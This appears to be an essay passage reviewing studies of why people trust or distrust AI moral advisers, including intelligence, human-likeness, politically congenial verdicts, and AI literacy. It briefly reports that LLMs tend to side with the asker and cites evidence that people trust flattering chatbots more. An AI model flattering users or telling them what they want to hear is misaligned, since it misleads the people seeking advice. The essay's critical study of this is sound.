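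People fill gaps in their knowledge of an adviser with impressions, which can raise trust for poor reasons. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether people think a more intelligent AI must also be more moral. They told 695 UK participants about either a man called Tom or an imaginary system called OmegaAI. In the groups that learned only how intelligent the man or system was, participants rated its or his morality higher when told that experts had found very high intelligence. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in those ratings.

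Another 739 people read about Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased either intelligence or morality. When intelligence rose, participants also gave higher ratings for morality, and the increase was 0.89 points larger for the AI than for the man on a seven-point scale. Trust also rose for the AI but not for the man. In further experiments, participants still inferred greater morality from greater intelligence when the researchers described intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which can be immoral.

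Myers and Everett note that more capable models currently tend to be closer to human moral intuitions, but they credit this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, someone who trusts a model because it is capable will often be correct by luck, since that person would also trust a capable model whose developers had skipped the safety training. Such trust is unwarranted, though it may be accurate at present.

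Seeming human may have a similar effect. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people, who read moral dilemmas and imagined asking an LLM for advice. Participants who found the LLM more human-like or alive tended to see it more as acting on its own intentions, and those who saw it that way tended to think it more capable of moral judgement. Participants who found it more intelligent or likeable also tended to think it more capable of moral judgement, but they did not tend to see it more as acting on its own intentions.

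The researchers did not vary any of these qualities or disclose anything about how an LLM works. Participants rated everything in a single survey, so a person who already liked chatbots may have given high marks throughout. The results therefore show which impressions go together, but not that a friendlier voice would give a chatbot more moral authority.

An experiment that varied a chatbot's manner suggests that the effect of manner depends on the stakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that participants generally trusted a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. In serious cases, they saw more moral agency in a chatbot that sounded competent, especially when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. A company could make the husband's adviser sound warm or competent without changing its verdicts, so it could easily manipulate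 trust that depends on tone.

### Verdicts that suit the listener

Trust can also depend on whether the listener already favours the AI's conclusion. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three experiments with 804 people in total. They described an imaginary AI system that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and loan managers. In a scenario designed to appeal to the left, it flagged a loan manager who rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In one designed to appeal to the right, it flagged a judge who ruled against polluting companies unusually often. Participants said whether the flagged person deserved an investigation, whether they trusted the AI's judgement, and whether the AI was fair.

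In the experiment with 201 people, those further to the right were relatively more willing to act on verdicts that suited conservatives. For each standard deviation in political position, the gap in willingness between the two kinds of verdict shifted by 0.31 standard deviations. For trust, the shift was 0.13, which was too uncertain to rule out zero. In the experiment with 301 people, the shifts were 0.20 for trust and 0.19 for willingness to act. When Liu and Moore asked 302 more people specifically about gay rights and the environment, trust again depended slightly on whether the verdict fitted their views.

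General attitudes to AI also mattered in two of the experiments, but they could not explain this pattern because the researchers had adjusted for them. The same person would trust the same kind of system more or less depending on whom it accused. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the effect in the first two experiments was stronger among people on the left. The samples may explain this, since only about a fifth of participants placed themselves right of centre.

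Liu and Moore interpret the results as motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting evidence when one likes the conclusion it supports. But some of the difference could come from people reasonably applying their background beliefs. A judge who often rules against polluters may be biased, or may hear a lot of good cases against them. Someone who thinks most companies accused of polluting are guilty has less reason to see the pattern as misconduct. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell participants how often the system's earlier accusations had proved correct. People who were only using their background beliefs should trust an accurate system more than an inaccurate one, even when it accused someone they admired.

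The danger is that people start to treat an adviser's agreement with them as proof of its quality. If the husband trusts the LLM because it told him that his lie was fine, he will trust it most when he least needs advice. The experiment in *Science* in which people trusted flattering chatbots more supports this concern.

### Why the results conflict

Depending on the study, people shun AI advisers, slightly prefer human ones, or follow both equally, but the studies measured different things. Someone who has to choose an adviser before reading any advice knows only that one is human and the other is a machine, so she has to choose on that basis. Once she has read two sensible replies, the label is just one of many things she can consider. So although people are less averse to AI advisers after reading the advice, their opinion of AI in general may not have changed.

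People who say how much they trust an adviser are usually judging the adviser as a whole, but when they follow its advice they are judging one answer. The husband's sister can think that a chatbot is often wrong about marriage and still be convinced that it is right about Saturday. Similarly, the cadets could question a robot's morals and still change their answers without contradicting themselves. Their behaviour is harder to excuse if they changed their answers merely because the advice was the last thing they read. That is a real possibility, because most of them changed back when the advice changed.

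Different facts about how an AI adviser works also affect trust differently. Learning that it adds up benefits tends to lower trust, learning that it is extremely intelligent raises trust, and learning something bad about its training may have little effect. These disclosures concern the adviser's values, abilities and training respectively, so there is no reason to expect "transparency" to have a single effect.

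People who prefer human experts to AI would not necessarily prefer just any human. Appiah is a well-known ethicist and Frederick Shields supposedly had a PhD, but the husband may be choosing between a colleague who has been divorced three times and an LLM.

Teaching users how LLMs work can lower their trust without making it any more warranted, although Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl recommended digital literacy to correct both too much and too little trust. Suppose a user follows 90% of sound advice and 60% of unsound advice. After learning that LLMs produce text by predicting it, she becomes warier and follows 60% of the sound advice and 30% of the unsound. Her W is still 0.3, and she now misses more of the sound advice. If she learned instead that LLMs tend to side with whoever is asking, she might start checking whether an answer considered the other person. She might then follow 85% of the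 sound advice and 20% of the unsound, which would raise her W to 0.65.

A questionnaire would record a fall in trust after either lesson, so an experiment on AI literacy needs to give people both good and bad advice afterwards, preferably including some bad advice that sounds good. All LLMs predict text, so knowing this can't help anyone choose between them. Test results for a particular model, such as how often its verdict changes when someone relabels the options, would be more useful.

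### Does lost trust show that the earlier approval was mistaken?

Suppose the sister approves of the advice about Saturday, then likes it less when she finds out that a chatbot wrote it. The advice hasn't changed, so if it was tactful and honest before she knew the source, it still is. Her original approval was a mistake only if it rested on something that the disclosure showed to be false. Her change of mind is therefore not by itself a reason to discount blind comparisons of people and machines.

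Sometimes it does. If she thought the writer had once been caught out in the same way and was speaking from experience, she gave the advice credit it didn't deserve. The disclosure might also make her read more carefully and notice a defect that was already there, which is that the advice leaves the husband with an awkward conversation on Saturday.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking people, before and after the disclosure, whether the answer is acceptable, whether anything is wrong with it, and whether they would consult the adviser again. If people's view of the answer stayed the same but they became less willing to consult the adviser again, their earlier approval would stand. The small change in ratings of GPT-4's advice when participants knew its source is consistent with this, although different participants saw the advice with and without labels.

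A change in trust doesn't by itself show whether people judge an answer better when they know it came from an AI. Judgements made without the AI label may be more accurate if the label lowers people's opinion of a good answer, but judgements made with it are more accurate if it makes people notice a serious omission. Someone has to examine the answer to find out which happened.

### Is lost trust only prejudice?

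People can rate identical advice lower because a machine wrote it without being prejudiced. Readers can't see what an adviser has left out, so they judge the advice partly by how reliable they think the adviser is in general.

Let s be the share of an adviser's answers that are sound, a the probability that a sound answer looks sound to the reader, and b the probability that an unsound one does. The probability that an answer is sound, given that it looks sound, is

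sa / [sa + (1 − s)b].

Suppose a friend and an LLM each give sound advice 80% of the time, and their sound advice looks sound 90% of the time. The friend's bad advice is usually clumsy, so it looks sound only 30% of the time. The LLM's bad advice is as fluent as its good advice, so it looks sound 80% of the time. Advice that looks sound then has a 92% chance of being sound if it came from the friend, but only an 82% chance if it came from the LLM. In this invented example, a reader would be right to trust the same words less after learning that they came from the LLM. If 95% of the LLM's advice were sound, the 82% would rise to 96%, and she should trust the LLM's advice more than the friend's.

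The same reasoning supports one of the reactions that might look like prejudice. In the 2025 experiment, Myers and Everett found that agreeing with an adviser raised people's expectations of agreeing with it again less when the adviser was an AI than when it was human. They suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. That would be the right attitude to System B, and it fits the evidence that LLMs can match people's judgements on familiar cases and fail on slightly different ones.

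People may also object to AI advisers for reasons unrelated to reliability. Some participants in the kidney interviews worried that AI lacks empathy. Someone might also think that advice about a marriage should come from a person who knows what it is to be hurt, or who would have to answer for the consequences. Others may dislike all moral deference because they think people should work out for themselves what is right. Landes and colleagues note that many philosophers also object to relying entirely on another person's moral advice, so this objection would apply to priests and professors as well as to chatbots.

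Still, prejudice may explain part of the effect. Most participants in the experiments had no figures like those in the example, and a general dislike of machines would produce the same drop in trust as a careful estimate of their reliability. To separate the two, researchers could show people the records of a human and an AI adviser on the same varied set of clear cases, including unfamiliar ones, and make a named person answerable for both advisers. If the records were equally good and people still expected worse advice from the AI, prejudice would be a likely explanation. If they expected equally good advice but still preferred the human, they would be expressing a view about who ought to give moral advice, which accuracy records could not disprove.
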